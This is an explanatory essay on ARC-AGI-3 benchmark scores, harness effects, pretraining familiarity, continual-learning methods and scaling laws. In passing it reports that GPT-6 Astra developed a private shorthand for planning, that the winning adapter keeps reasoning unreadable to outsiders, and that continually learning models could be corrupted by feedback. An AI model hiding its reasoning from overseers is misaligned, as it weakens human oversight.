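In ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, the player has to find the kind of evidence that a grid puzzle provides at the start. The test consists of 135 small turn-based games. At each turn the player receives a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours and a list of permitted actions with names such as ACTION3. The player isn't told what the actions do, what the coloured shapes are or how to win. In one game, the player has to rotate a bucket of paint, line it up and dip it to reproduce a picture shown in the corner.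 *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes the aim as measuring how efficiently a system adapts to something new, without help from language or outside knowledge.

The score therefore depends on how many actions a system needs. For each level of a game, it is

$$\text{score}=\min\left[1,\ \left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{AI actions}}\right)^2\right]$$

According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the human figure comes from the second-best of ten people who played the game for the first time. If that person needed 10 actions, an AI that needs 12 scores 69 percent, one that needs 20 scores 25 percent, and one that needs 100 scores 1 percent. Because the ratio is squared, an AI that tries everything until something works scores close to zero. Later levels carry more weight because they require a better understanding of the game.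 Only actions that change the game count, so thinking for longer doesn't lower a model's score.

This standard is hard for people too. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's records that the average tester scored 48 percent, which is what a player would get by taking 44 percent more actions than the second-best player on every level. The blogger Alberto gave a much higher figure in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, writing that humans reliably score above 90 percent. ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100 percent of the games is compatible with OpenAI's estimate, because it means only that people solved every game, however efficiently the average person did so.

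### From under 1 percent to 100 percent

The scores went from almost nothing to the maximum in eight months.

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness (percent) | Provider Adapter harness (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | All leading models tested | under 1 | – |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.4 | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
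| By December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| By December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| By December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | – |

The December figures come from Faisal. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) had already reported in mid-November that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3.

The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes ARC Prize's study of 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In a game about pouring paint, Opus 4.7 knew by its fourth step that one action rotated the bucket and by its sixth that another poured the paint, but it never worked out that it had to line the bucket up first. GPT-5.5 decided that a game about combinations of keys might be Breakout, with a paddle and bricks, and wasted actions on that theory. Both models kept mistaking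 new games for old ones such as Tetris and Pong, as a model would if it could only recognize familiar tasks and not learn new ones.

Later models made fewer such mistakes and wrote down more of the rules. Opus 5 translated games into algebraic notation and came up with its own equations for reflections. GPT-6 Astra recorded the mechanics of each game as logical rules and, according to ARC Prize, developed a private shorthand to track the game and plan its moves. This is close to the new program that Chollet thinks an unfamiliar task requires.

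Astra also needed less experience than people did. It used fewer actions than the median tester on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer on average. The median is a lower bar than the second-best player, who sets the standard for the score. Still, Astra's result is remarkable on a test designed around something people did well and machines did badly.

The run that scored 99.9 percent used a great deal of computation and cost $18,817. ARC Prize estimates that the energy a human brain uses in a 90-minute session, long enough to try about nine games, would cost less than a cent. People would still be far ahead on an efficiency measure that included energy. But counting actions is more useful for someone who wants to know how many claims a model will botch before it gets one right. More reasoning can also save money. With the Standard harness, Astra's run cost $26,098 at maximum reasoning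 effort and $48,090 at medium effort, because the extra reasoning reduced the number of moves.

### One model, two scores

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in one set-up and 99.9 percent in the other, with the same weights. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next, in a form that outsiders can't read, and condenses the conversation when it gets too long.

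ARC Prize changed its rules before settling on this arrangement. In March the official leaderboard allowed no custom software around the model and gave every model the same prompt. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published on 29 July, OpenAI complained that this setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, and once the record passed 175,000 characters, the oldest moves were dropped too. OpenAI reran the 25 public games with two ordinary settings from its products, one that retains reasoning and one that summarizes old material. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

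Chollet largely accepted the point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings available to every customer, as long as testers report them clearly. ARC Prize has published both kinds of score since September.

The change made it easy to compare scores from different harnesses. Many reports of Astra's launch compared its 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, and TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's own coverage did too. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent and Sol 7.8 percent. With reasoning retained, the closest comparison is 99.9 percent for Astra and 38.3 percent for Sol, though Sol's score is for the public games, which seem to be somewhat easier. Both comparisons show a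 very large improvement in two months.

OpenAI also changed several figures in its launch post after publication, but those were for other benchmarks and, in some cases, other companies' models. Its draft for journalists gave 98.6 percent for ARC-AGI-3, which matches ARC Prize's result for Astra at maximum effort. The 99.9 percent came from a run at lower effort. Chollet gave the Standard score as 66 percent in a post, but ARC Prize's published table lists 62.7 percent.

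People who regard the adapter as outside help can point to ARC Prize's original reason for banning harnesses, which was that an ordinary person can work out these games without special equipment, so a truly general system should be able to as well. The Standard harness does allow notes, and choosing what to write down is part of learning. If Astra loses important information because it didn't write it down, that is arguably Astra's own failure. Each company's adapter also works differently, so a comparison between companies partly measures their software. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the complaint that OpenAI's adapter is proprietary and closed to its rivals.

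On the other reading, the adapter supplies only the memory that any learner has. A person who plays one of these games remembers what she was thinking a moment ago. Few people would do well if they lost their train of thought after every move and had only a notepad to go by, like an employee who had to work out each claim afresh after every phone call. OpenAI trains its models to build on their earlier reasoning and sells them that way. The adapter contains nothing about the games, and any developer who uses OpenAI's models can switch on the same features, which TNW notes are documented. (Rivals can't use them with their own models, so the complaint in Live Science is also correct.)

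The second reading seems better if the question is how fast the model can learn a game. Astra scored 96.7 percent with the adapter even when the testers set its reasoning effort to none. This beat its best score with the Standard harness by 34 points, so Astra needed access to what it had already worked out, not long deliberation before every move. The Standard score is still useful because it measures how well a model can manage its own memory without help, and many real jobs will last longer than any provider's summaries were designed for.

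Other harnesses contribute much more of the solution. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes a harness called Schema that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything seen so far, and use it to plan moves. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, Schema reached 99 percent on the public games, although Opus 4.8 alone had scored only 1.5 percent on the official test. The scoring was generous, since the stronger model retried any game with a score below 80 and the better result counted. But the models' weights never changed, so they must already have had most of the necessary abilities.

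A harness can also be too closely fitted to one game. In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 used a hand-made harness and scored 97.1 percent on a game the harness's builders knew, but zero on one they didn't. The builders had done most of the learning behind the high score.

### Training on similar puzzles

Even a model that has never seen a particular game may have practised on thousands like it. ARC Prize keeps most of its games secret, which prevents developers from training on the answers, but the format has been public since March. A company could generate similar games and use reinforcement learning to reward a model for exploring and discovering the rules.

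There were signs of something similar with the older puzzles. ARC Prize (2025) reported that a Gemini 3 model received the grids only as numbers, yet referred in its reasoning to the colours that ARC assigns to those numbers, which nobody had told it. Its training data evidently included a lot of ARC material. That doesn't mean it had memorized the hidden test puzzles, but this kind of puzzle was already familiar to it.

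For ARC-AGI-3, the most useful evidence is a private test called Witness, which Guanghan Ning built from other interactive puzzle games. Claude Opus 5 had raised the record on ARC-AGI-3 nearly fourfold. On Witness it scored 43.4, about the same as Fable 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3, and its gain over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle made from common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

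A player who knows the rules before the first move hasn't learned them from the game. In Chollet's terms, it has priors that fit the game, so its score is little evidence of how it would cope without them. Ning would expect this pattern from training on puzzles of this genre, but Witness can't show what data Anthropic used, and Anthropic hasn't explained the gain. The evidence is also limited to one person's test and two cases.

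Astra's results elsewhere raise the same suspicion. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 61 on a broad index of abilities, no higher than the model it replaced, according to TNW. It did better on long office tasks but worse on several others, including banking support. If Astra had become much faster at learning everything, it would probably have shown a clearer improvement on this index, although most of the index measures what a model can already do.

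This is not a reason to dismiss the scores. The transformers that Kirsch and colleagues trained on thousands of scrambled digit tasks could then learn about clothing, and a model that practises on thousands of invented games may become better at exploring in general. Human testers had played games before too. But the insurer would have to try the model on claims to find out how far the ability extends beyond games, because the scores don't measure that.

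### Rules that always hold

ARC Prize warned when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove that a system is an AGI. The games' fixed rules are an important limit. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and each level has a definite end.

This makes learning far easier than it is in most jobs. If pressing a key rotates the bucket, one press is enough to find out. In a claims office, a learner might need to find out whether 60 percent or 40 percent of claims with some odd feature are fraudulent. To be 95 percent sure, they would need to know the outcome of about 65 such claims, which would take more than three years at 20 a year. Even a more intelligent learner would need that many cases unless they had other knowledge to draw on. The learner also has to decide which features to keep track of and when the evidence is good enough to act on. ARC-AGI-3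 doesn't test any of this, so we can't use it to judge whether Astra would be better or worse at it than a person.

The games in ARC-AGI-3 also don't require anything new. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, and that test is supposed to require solvers to invent ideas. ARC-AGI-3 still distinguishes between smaller systems. Tufa Labs won the 2026 competition on it with a score of 72.56 percent, and a $700,000 prize remains unclaimed.

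### How much experience people need

A person who spends ten minutes on one of these games already has years of experience, which is comparable to Astra's pretraining, though the two seem to differ greatly in size. A pretraining run on ten trillion tokens, or about 7.5 trillion words, uses 50,000 times as many words as a person hears by age 20.

Part of the gap exists because developers have had little reason to use less training text. The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest, limits entrants to 100 million words, about as many as a child has heard by 13. In the first round, in 2023, the winning transformers did better on the organizers' tests than some models trained on trillions of words. Most of these tests cover grammar and the understanding of short texts, so the result suggests that a transformer can learn how a language works from roughly as many words as a child hears. It doesn't suggest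 that a transformer could learn law or chemistry from them, because those words wouldn't include the necessary facts.

The small models had an advantage over children because they could go through the same text many times. In the 2024 round, scores correlated closely with the amount of computation used, so a network can evidently make up for some missing text with extra computation. The 2025 rules limited entrants to ten passes over the data. A child hears most sentences only once and still learns the language, but also learns from sight, touch and parents who answer questions, which a word count leaves out.

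Driving is the other standard comparison. Sutskever's teenager learns in about ten hours, or perhaps 300 miles, whereas companies have trained and tested self-driving cars over many millions of miles. Ten hours is a low estimate, since many American states require around 50 hours of supervised practice. New drivers are also fairly dangerous, and nobody would license a robot taxi that drove as badly. More importantly, by 16 the teenager has been awake for about 90,000 hours and has spent most of them watching things move and moving among them. She has also been a passenger for years. Learning to drive is a small last step after long general preparation, so it looks rather like a pretrained model learning a game from a few dozen actions.

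So the comparison depends on when we start counting. People need vastly less language than the leading models if we count everything since birth or since random weights, but Astra needs fewer actions than people in ARC-AGI-3's games if we count only the new task. Nobody has a comparable measurement for most jobs. An employer usually cares about the new task, because the cost of pretraining is spread across every copy of a model. The amount of data used in pretraining matters more in areas where large amounts of data don't exist. There may be ten trillion tokens of web pages and code, but there are far fewer about how garages in one county pad their bills, so a model can learn about those bills quickly only if what it learned elsewhere happens to carry over.

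### Whether evolution counts as training

Amodei would count evolution as part of people's training, but Sutskever thinks evolution can't explain how well people learn recent subjects such as mathematics.

The size of the genome limits what people can inherit. It has about three billion letters, each worth two bits, which comes to 750 megabytes. The weights of the language model Chinchilla take up nearly 200 times as much space. Genes can contain a plan for the brain's wiring, some drives and a way of learning, but not a library of facts or separate settings for each of the brain's 10¹⁴ connections. On this view, evolution was more like the decades researchers spent trying out architectures and training methods than like pretraining on text.

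If that is right, Sutskever and Amodei are each partly right. People have a better method of learning from scratch, as Sutskever thinks, but it took hundreds of millions of years to evolve, so its existence doesn't show that researchers have overlooked something simple. A defender of Amodei could add that a short description can still be a very strong prior. Seven hundred megabytes would be more than enough to encode a disposition to see the world in terms of objects, causes and other people's intentions, and a child with that disposition would need far fewer examples of everything.

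Small systems built for the ARC puzzles suggest that the right built-in preference can replace a great deal of data on a narrow kind of puzzle. CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and colleagues, has no pretraining. It trains a network only on the puzzle it is trying to solve and looks for the shortest description of that puzzle. According to ARC Prize, it solves between 20 and 34 percent of the ARC-AGI-1 tasks, from a few grids each. The same approach gets about 4 percent on ARC-AGI-2. A larger network, also trained from scratch, reached 35.69 percent on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard in 2026, according to Faisal. It has 76 million weights, which is still tiny beside the leading models. Nobody has yet found a preference that does the same for language, driving and insurance together, as whatever people inherit seems to do.

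## Whether a transformer can keep what it learns

GPT-6 Astra needs fewer actions than most people to work out an unfamiliar game, but these games take a person only about ten minutes. A claims handler has to keep learning for months and still use in December what she learned in March. Researchers call this continual learning. A transformer could in principle store new experience in its weights, but training it on something new tends to damage its older abilities.

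### How a new task overwrites an old one

Suppose a model uses only two weights to score how suspicious an insurance claim is. It adds the first weight if the claim arrived late and the second if a garage the insurer trusts did the repairs. A late claim should score 2 if the garage is trusted and 3 if it isn't, so the right weights are 3 and −1.

Both weights start at 0, and in the first month all the claims are late and come from trusted garages. Both weights contribute to the score, so training raises them equally until each reaches 1 and the scores are correct. In the second month, all the claims are late and come from other garages. The second weight doesn't affect their scores, so training changes only the first. With a step size of 0.5, it goes from 1 to 2, then to 2.5 and 2.75, and eventually settles at 3. Late claims from other garages now get the right score, but the score for late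 claims from trusted garages has risen from 2 to 4, which wrongly marks them as more suspicious than those from other garages.

The loss fell at every step of the second month, and nothing in that month's data revealed the damage to what the model had learned earlier. This damage is called catastrophic forgetting, and researchers first described it in 1989, according to *Continual Learning Exam* (2026). Each weight in a large network takes part in many tasks, so new training can damage much more than it could in a small one.

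*Nested Learning* (2025), by researchers at Google, calls forgetting a natural consequence of compression, because a network with limited capacity has to drop something to make room. Limited capacity must eventually cause forgetting, but the two-weight model forgot even though it had room for both tasks, so a larger network won't necessarily forget less. The news site Transformer reports some evidence that larger language models forget more.

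If the insurer mixes claims from the first month into the second, training does reach 3 and −1. This remedy, called replay, requires keeping the old data and processing it again. For a large language model, that can cost millions of dollars each time. Another remedy, regularization, makes important weights harder to change. IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* gives the example of elastic weight consolidation, which DeepMind introduced in 2017. It adds a penalty to the loss on the new task:

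$$L=L_{\text{new}}+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(w_i-w_i^{*})^2$$

Here $w_i^{*}$ is the value of a weight after the old task, $F_i$ measures how much the old task depends on it, and λ (lambda) sets the strength of the penalty. In the example, both weights mattered equally for the first month's claims. With λ and both values of *F* at 1, and half the squared error as the loss, training stops with the weights at 2 and 1. The model has forgotten half as much as before, but has also learned only half of the new task.

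These methods can work well when the tasks are similar. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) tested continual-learning methods on five years of data from Bosch, where 25 product configurations entered production over time and the machines generated too much data to keep. The methods reduced cost-related measures by more than 40 percent compared with alternatives such as ordinary further training. However, predicting when machines need maintenance is a much narrower task than what a language model does.

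The brain divides the work between two systems. The hippocampus stores new memories quickly, in groups of neurons that overlap relatively little, so a new memory leaves most of the others intact. The neocortex changes slowly and is more like an artificial network. According to a widely held theory, the hippocampus later replays recent experiences, partly during sleep, so that the neocortex can absorb them along with older ones. A language model also has a fast store, its context, and a slow one, its weights, but in ordinary use nothing passes from the context to the weights.

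### Networks that stop learning

Long training can also make a network worse at learning anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with a long series of small tasks. In each task, the network had to learn to tell a new pair of picture types apart, such as cats and houses. It never had to remember an earlier pair, so forgetting could not hurt its scores. On early tasks it got up to 88 percent right. By the 2,000th task, it did about as badly as a network with no hidden layers.

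In another experiment, a simulated ant learned to walk by reinforcement learning. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. By 20 million steps it failed at every attempt, although the task had not changed. Most of the units in its network had become dormant, meaning they were hardly ever active.

Dohare and colleagues, who include Sutton, proposed a remedy called continual backpropagation. It trains the network in the usual way but also resets a few of the least useful units to fresh random weights. The usefulness of unit *i* is a running average:

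$$u_i\leftarrow\eta\,u_i+(1-\eta)\,|h_i|\sum_k|w_{ik}|$$

Here $h_i$ is the unit's output, the $w_{ik}$ are its weights into the next layer, and η (eta) is close to 1. A unit with a typical output of 0.01 and outgoing weights that add up to 2 scores 0.02. A unit with an output of 0.8 and weights that add up to 3 scores 2.4, so the method would reset the first one. According to *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026), which tested the method in robotics, several updates usually pass before one unit is reset.

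With this method, the picture network kept its ability to learn for as long as Dohare and colleagues tested it. A standard penalty on large weights also helped a lot. But neither result shows that a network can keep old knowledge. When they tested a network on a growing set of categories, they kept training it on the old ones to leave forgetting out of the experiment. They also did not test large language models, because a systematic study would have cost too much. So it is unclear how soon a leading transformer would lose its ability to learn if it were trained every day for years.

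### Keeping experience as text

The easiest way to avoid damaging the weights is to leave them unchanged and store the experience as text. Snorkel AI's Continual Learning Bench, from June 2026, compares several ways of doing this. In one of its six tasks, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database. The agent has to find out for itself that prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. Halfway through, a migration renames tables and changes formats, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

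The benchmark runs every system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once with a fresh start on each question, and calculates

$$\text{gain}=\frac{\text{score with experience}-\text{score from a fresh start}}{\text{maximum score}-\text{score from a fresh start}}$$

A system that scores 40 out of 100 from a fresh start and 55 with experience has gained 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25 percent. This measure separates learning from prior ability, which most benchmarks mix together.

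| How the system keeps its experience | Model | Gain (percent) | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full record in the context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 | $30.40 |
| Claude Code, which condenses long records | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9 | $38.60 |
| Notes that the model writes for itself | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2 | $31.50 |
| Full record in the context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | $18.40 |
| Mem0, which extracts facts and looks up the ten most relevant | GPT-5.4 | 20.2 | $18.30 |
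| ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons | GPT-5.4 | 8.6 | $62.80 |
| Notes that the model writes for itself | GPT-5.4 | 7.8 | $14.30 |

Keeping the full record got the best score, but with GPT-5.4 the retrieval system Mem0 did as well at the same cost, and the margins of error are several points wide. Most clearly, both models did worse with their own notes than with the full record, presumably because they left out things that turned out to matter. Condensing the record seems to lose less than taking notes, and it was part of the set-up that helped GPT-6 Astra so much on ARC-AGI-3.

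Even the best system achieved only a quarter of the possible improvement. Many agents kept wrong beliefs they had formed early, even after feedback showed their answers were wrong. The tasks are short compared with a job, since most have only tens of questions. The models date from spring 2026 or earlier, so the strongest current ones might do better.

### Adding or changing weights

Low-rank adaptation, the "sticky notes in a cookbook" method, freezes a matrix of weights *W* and adds the product of two thin matrices:

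$$W'=W+BA$$

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. If *B* has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and *A* has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, together they contain 65,536 weights, or 0.4 percent as many. The insurer could store a separate module for each office and remove one that turned out badly without changing the original weights.

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) uses such modules in a system called SEAL. The model reads a passage and writes out its implications. It then trains on its own text and answers questions about the passage without seeing it. Reinforcement learning rewards text that leads to better answers. This raised the share of correct answers from 33.5 to 47.0 percent, and SEAL's training text worked better than text written by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model. A model with the passage in its context would presumably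 do better, so the method makes most sense when there is too much text to fit.

SEAL needs a lot of computation because it has to try out many updates to learn which ones help. In an experiment on grid puzzles, it made 15 updated copies of the model for every training task. Small modules also don't prevent forgetting when one update follows another. *STABLE* (2025) points out that SEAL's successive edits can overwrite earlier ones, and adds a gate that tests each edit before accepting it.

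A more radical design lets part of the network change while it is running, which researchers call test-time training. In *Titans* (2025), from Google, ordinary attention handles recent text, and a small memory network alongside it changes its own weights to store older material. It stores the most when something surprises it, that is, when it predicts badly:

$$S_t=\eta_t S_{t-1}-\theta_t\nabla\ell(M_{t-1};x_t),\qquad M_t=(1-\alpha_t)M_{t-1}+S_t$$

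$M_t$ is the memory's weights after token $x_t$, and ℓ is the memory's prediction error. The gradient $\nabla\ell$ is the direction of weight change that raises the error fastest, so the update moves the weights the opposite way, by an amount that depends on θ (theta). The term with η (eta) carries over some of the surprise from earlier tokens, and α (alpha) controls how much old content fades.

Suppose a memory with a single weight stores how many towing charges a garage puts on a bill. The weight is 1, and a bill arrives with 2 charges. If θ is 0.5, the loss is half the squared error, and there is no carry-over or fading, the weight moves to 1.5. A second bill with 2 charges moves it to 1.75. A bill that matched the stored value would leave the weight unchanged.

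*Nested Learning* extends this to several parts that change at different speeds. Fast parts handle the immediate context, slower ones capture more stable patterns, and the deepest layers hardly change. IBM reports that Google's prototype, Hope, predicted text better than a standard transformer, and that both Hope and Titans beat some rival designs at finding a detail in a long text. These tests measure language modelling and recall, so they don't show that either system could learn a job. *Titans Revisited* (2025) found the original Titans results hard to reproduce, because Google had released no code and left several design choices vague.

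A memory of this kind helps with continual learning only if the operator saves its weights between sessions, and saving them has drawbacks. Gabe Goodhart of IBM notes that companies trust a model partly because it works the same way today as it did yesterday. A model that kept changing could behave differently for each user, which would make it harder to test and secure. If it learned from all feedback, it could also learn from people trying to corrupt it.

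### Models that edit weights directly

In November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT had GPT-6 Astra repair another model without training it. That model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, is a small language model that tended to repeat itself until it ran out of space. Astra examined the model's weights and its answers to practice problems, traced the repetition to a direction in two layers, and changed 131,072 of about 800 million weights. The small model's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose from 7.9 to 48.1 percent, according to the Russian technology site iXBT.com. The successful session took about 20 hours, according to Inc. Russia.

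The improvement came mostly from removing a fault that kept the model from finishing most of its answers. The edit cut the share of answers that hit the length limit from 93 percent to 33 percent. The model evidently had enough mathematical ability before the edit. Astra achieved no significant gain with Gemma 3 270M, which rarely got stuck in this way, because ordinary mistakes in arithmetic and algebra had no single cause that Astra could remove. Hindustan Times reports that the edited models were thousands of times smaller than Astra, and quotes the Oxford researcher Fazl Barez, who suspects that Astra had learned the technique from experiments that people had published.

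*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) went further and let a model edit itself. The researchers gave a 27-billion-weight version of Qwen3.5 access to its weights, its marked answers and a limited number of test runs, and blocked ordinary training. In the main experiment, the model could submit an edit or withdraw it after a check on problems it had not seen.

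Three of the eight sessions produced an edit. In the other five, the model withdrew, usually because everything it tried had failed its own tests. Two sessions under an earlier version of the rules had also produced no edit. On 490 new mathematics problems, the unedited model scored 57.2 percent, and the three edits brought it to 57.8, 61.3 and 63.8 percent. The first of these gains was too small to distinguish from chance.

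The gains did not accumulate, although Fan and colleagues present this as a model that keeps getting better. Every session started from the original weights, and each new edit replaced the last. The sessions differed only in their random seeds, so their order was arbitrary, and three results come in rising order by chance one time in six. The best edit changed a single setting, which controls how quickly information fades, by the same amount in 48 layers. The share of answers that ran out of space fell by 7.5 points while accuracy rose by 6.6 points, so this edit too seems to have worked mainly by helping the model finish its answers.

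It also did so in linear-attention layers, which a standard transformer doesn't have. Models of the same family with 4 and 9 billion weights broke themselves when they tried to edit their weights, and the smallest, with 2 billion, made no edit. The largest model's ability to find a fault and test a repair is impressive and may become useful for maintaining models. But neither experiment shows a model storing new knowledge from its work, such as the habits of a particular garage.

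### Simulated jobs and the forecasts for 2026

Several new benchmarks imitate a period of employment. The one in *MetaClaw* (2026) has 934 questions over 44 simulated working days, with rules that change in response to user feedback. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) has five series of 100 tasks and lets agents save and revise skills as they work. In *The Agent's First Day* (2026), agents act as trainees who must explore, ask for help and schedule several tasks. The best model tested, Gemini 3 Flash, succeeded in 35 percent of cases, and GPT-5.1 in 23 percent.

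*Continual Learning Exam*, from October 2026, is the most extensive test of whether agents keep what they learn. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 series of assignments for roles in fields such as finance, health care and law. Each series has five levels, and an agent has to pass one to reach the next. Later levels draw on details from earlier ones, such as a client's preferences or a procedure that worked. The models' weights stay frozen, but the agents can keep notes and skills. They also get feedback and a second attempt after each failure. Even so, the best agent, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7 percent of the levels and completed 23.3 percent of the series.

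These figures show little sign of learning. A system with a 75 percent chance of passing each level it reached, regardless of experience, would complete 24 percent of the series and pass 46 percent of the levels, almost exactly matching the results. If the later levels are harder, the agent could still be learning some even though its pass rate stays steady. To find out, one would have to run the same agent with its notes erased, as Snorkel AI does.

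Some businesses already update a model's weights from experience, but in batches. Datawizz (2026) announced a service that collects users' corrections and other outcomes, trains a specialized model on them, and tests each update before release. If staff edit a model's suggested replies to customers, for instance, the edits become training examples. The company says that "continuous" does not mean always on. Its announcement includes no measurements of how much models improve.

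Forecasts about continual learning differed widely. Patel wrote in mid-2025 that it would not be solved within the next few years. That August, Amodei said there was some evidence that it was less difficult than it seemed. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026.

By early December 2026, that had not happened in the sense most researchers mean. No leading company appears to have released a general-purpose model that updates its own weights from everyday use, and in June Snorkel AI still described continual learning as an open problem. Douglas could point out that agents now work for days, keep notes between contexts and search their earlier work. Whether that is satisfying depends on whether one thinks learning has to change the weights.

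### Whether notes and a long context are enough

Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI thinks researchers are drawn to continual learning because it is an attractive puzzle, but that continued scaling will give "something indistinguishable from how humans do it". Patel gives the argument in more detail in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, though he ultimately disagrees with it. Companies often say that new employees take six months to become productive. On this argument, a model whose context could hold those six months would not need to change its weights.

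Snorkel AI's results include a good example for this side. With frozen weights, Claude Code achieved 65.1 percent of the possible improvement on forecasting sales and 43.6 percent on the database task. An agent that has found out that electronics prices are in cents can preserve that fact in a single line of text.

The practical difficulty is the length of the context. At 100,000 tokens a day, six months of work comes to about 12.5 million tokens, roughly twelve times what DeepSeek-V4 accepts. Standard attention would need about 150 times as many comparisons as it does for a million tokens. More efficient forms of attention may make the computation manageable, but models also tend to get worse as the context grows. Amodei told Patel that this can happen when developers train a model on short contexts and then run it on long ones. Patel takes this as a hint that skill at short tasks doesn't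 automatically carry over to long ones.

Patel mainly objects that a growing record is a poor substitute for understanding. He thinks people compress what they learn, and that this helps them generalize. Some people can recall random tables of numbers years later, which resembles the exact recall that models have in context, but this ability isn't what makes someone good at a job. Patel also says that people have no separate store that keeps growing as they learn. The hippocampus complicates that comparison because it is a separate store, though it seems to pass much of its content on.

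The benchmark also has an example for this side, a task in which agents analyse a series of medical studies full of misleading correlations. Experts had confirmed that there was something to learn, yet the best system scored hardly better with experience than from a fresh start. The record of every earlier study was in its context, so missing information can't explain the failure. It needed better judgement about which patterns to trust, which is hard to put in a note.

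Copies of a model working in thousands of offices encounter things that no training environment contains, such as how a real court case or election campaign turns out. At present the model retains almost none of this experience. Patel compares the model to a brilliant graduate student who gets more and more classroom exercises but is never allowed to take an internship. A context can't hold the records of thousands of offices, so pooling them would require some form of training.

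Even so, Patel's own estimate that models need about a million times as much experience as people during training seriously weakens the argument for learning in the weights. If a claims office sees 20 cases of a local fraud in a year, ordinary training on those cases would probably teach a model very little, whereas it can learn something useful from the same 20 cases in its context. Learning in the weights would help only if training became much more efficient, or if a model could first turn a few cases into a lot of good training text, as SEAL is designed to do. A fair test would give both approaches the same cases in the same order. Snorkel AI's benchmark allows this, but its first results included no system that changes its weights.

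## Whether the architecture matters or only the scale

Titans and Hope alter the transformer to give it a lasting memory. Researchers have proposed many other changes since 2017, including designs that drop attention altogether. If most designs would do about equally well with the same data and computation, the new architecture that some critics want would make little difference. But if some designs get far more out of the same computation, the claim that scale is enough is incomplete until someone says which design to scale.

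### What a scaling law predicts

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from the resources used to train it. Researchers fit it to a series of training runs of different sizes. For computation, it usually has the form that Cowsik and colleagues found in their self-play experiment:

$$L(C)=E+A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

*C* is again computation, and *E* is the level at which the curve flattens. The constant *A* sets the size of the removable part of the loss, and the exponent α sets how fast it shrinks. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) fitted a version without *E* to transformers trained on text and found an exponent of about 0.05.

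With an exponent that small, progress is steady but requires large increases in computation. Suppose *E* and *A* are both 1, and *C* counts multiples of the smallest run. The table compares this method with two hypothetical improvements. The first improves the constant, which is equivalent to doubling the computation at every scale, and the second raises the exponent from 0.05 to 0.06.

| Computation | Loss, original method | Loss, better constant | Loss, better exponent | Extra computation the original needs to match the better exponent |
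|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.97 | 2.00 | none |
| 100 | 1.79 | 1.77 | 1.76 | 2.5 times |
| 10,000 | 1.63 | 1.61 | 1.58 | 6.3 times |
| 1,000,000 | 1.50 | 1.48 | 1.44 | 16 times |

The better constant always gives a twofold improvement. The better exponent gives no improvement in the smallest run and a 16-fold improvement in the largest, and it would do worse than the original in runs smaller than the one in the first row. A researcher who tested both only on small models would choose the better constant, even though the better exponent helps more in the largest run.

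### Comparisons between architectures

Kaplan and colleagues also trained LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), the standard recurrent design before the transformer. An LSTM has to carry all its information about earlier tokens in a state of fixed size. LSTMs predicted the first tokens of a passage about as well as transformers of the same size. But their predictions stopped improving after fewer than 100 tokens, while the transformers' predictions kept improving through the whole 1,024-token context. So the transformer's advantage came from making better use of its context, which in-context learning also depends on.

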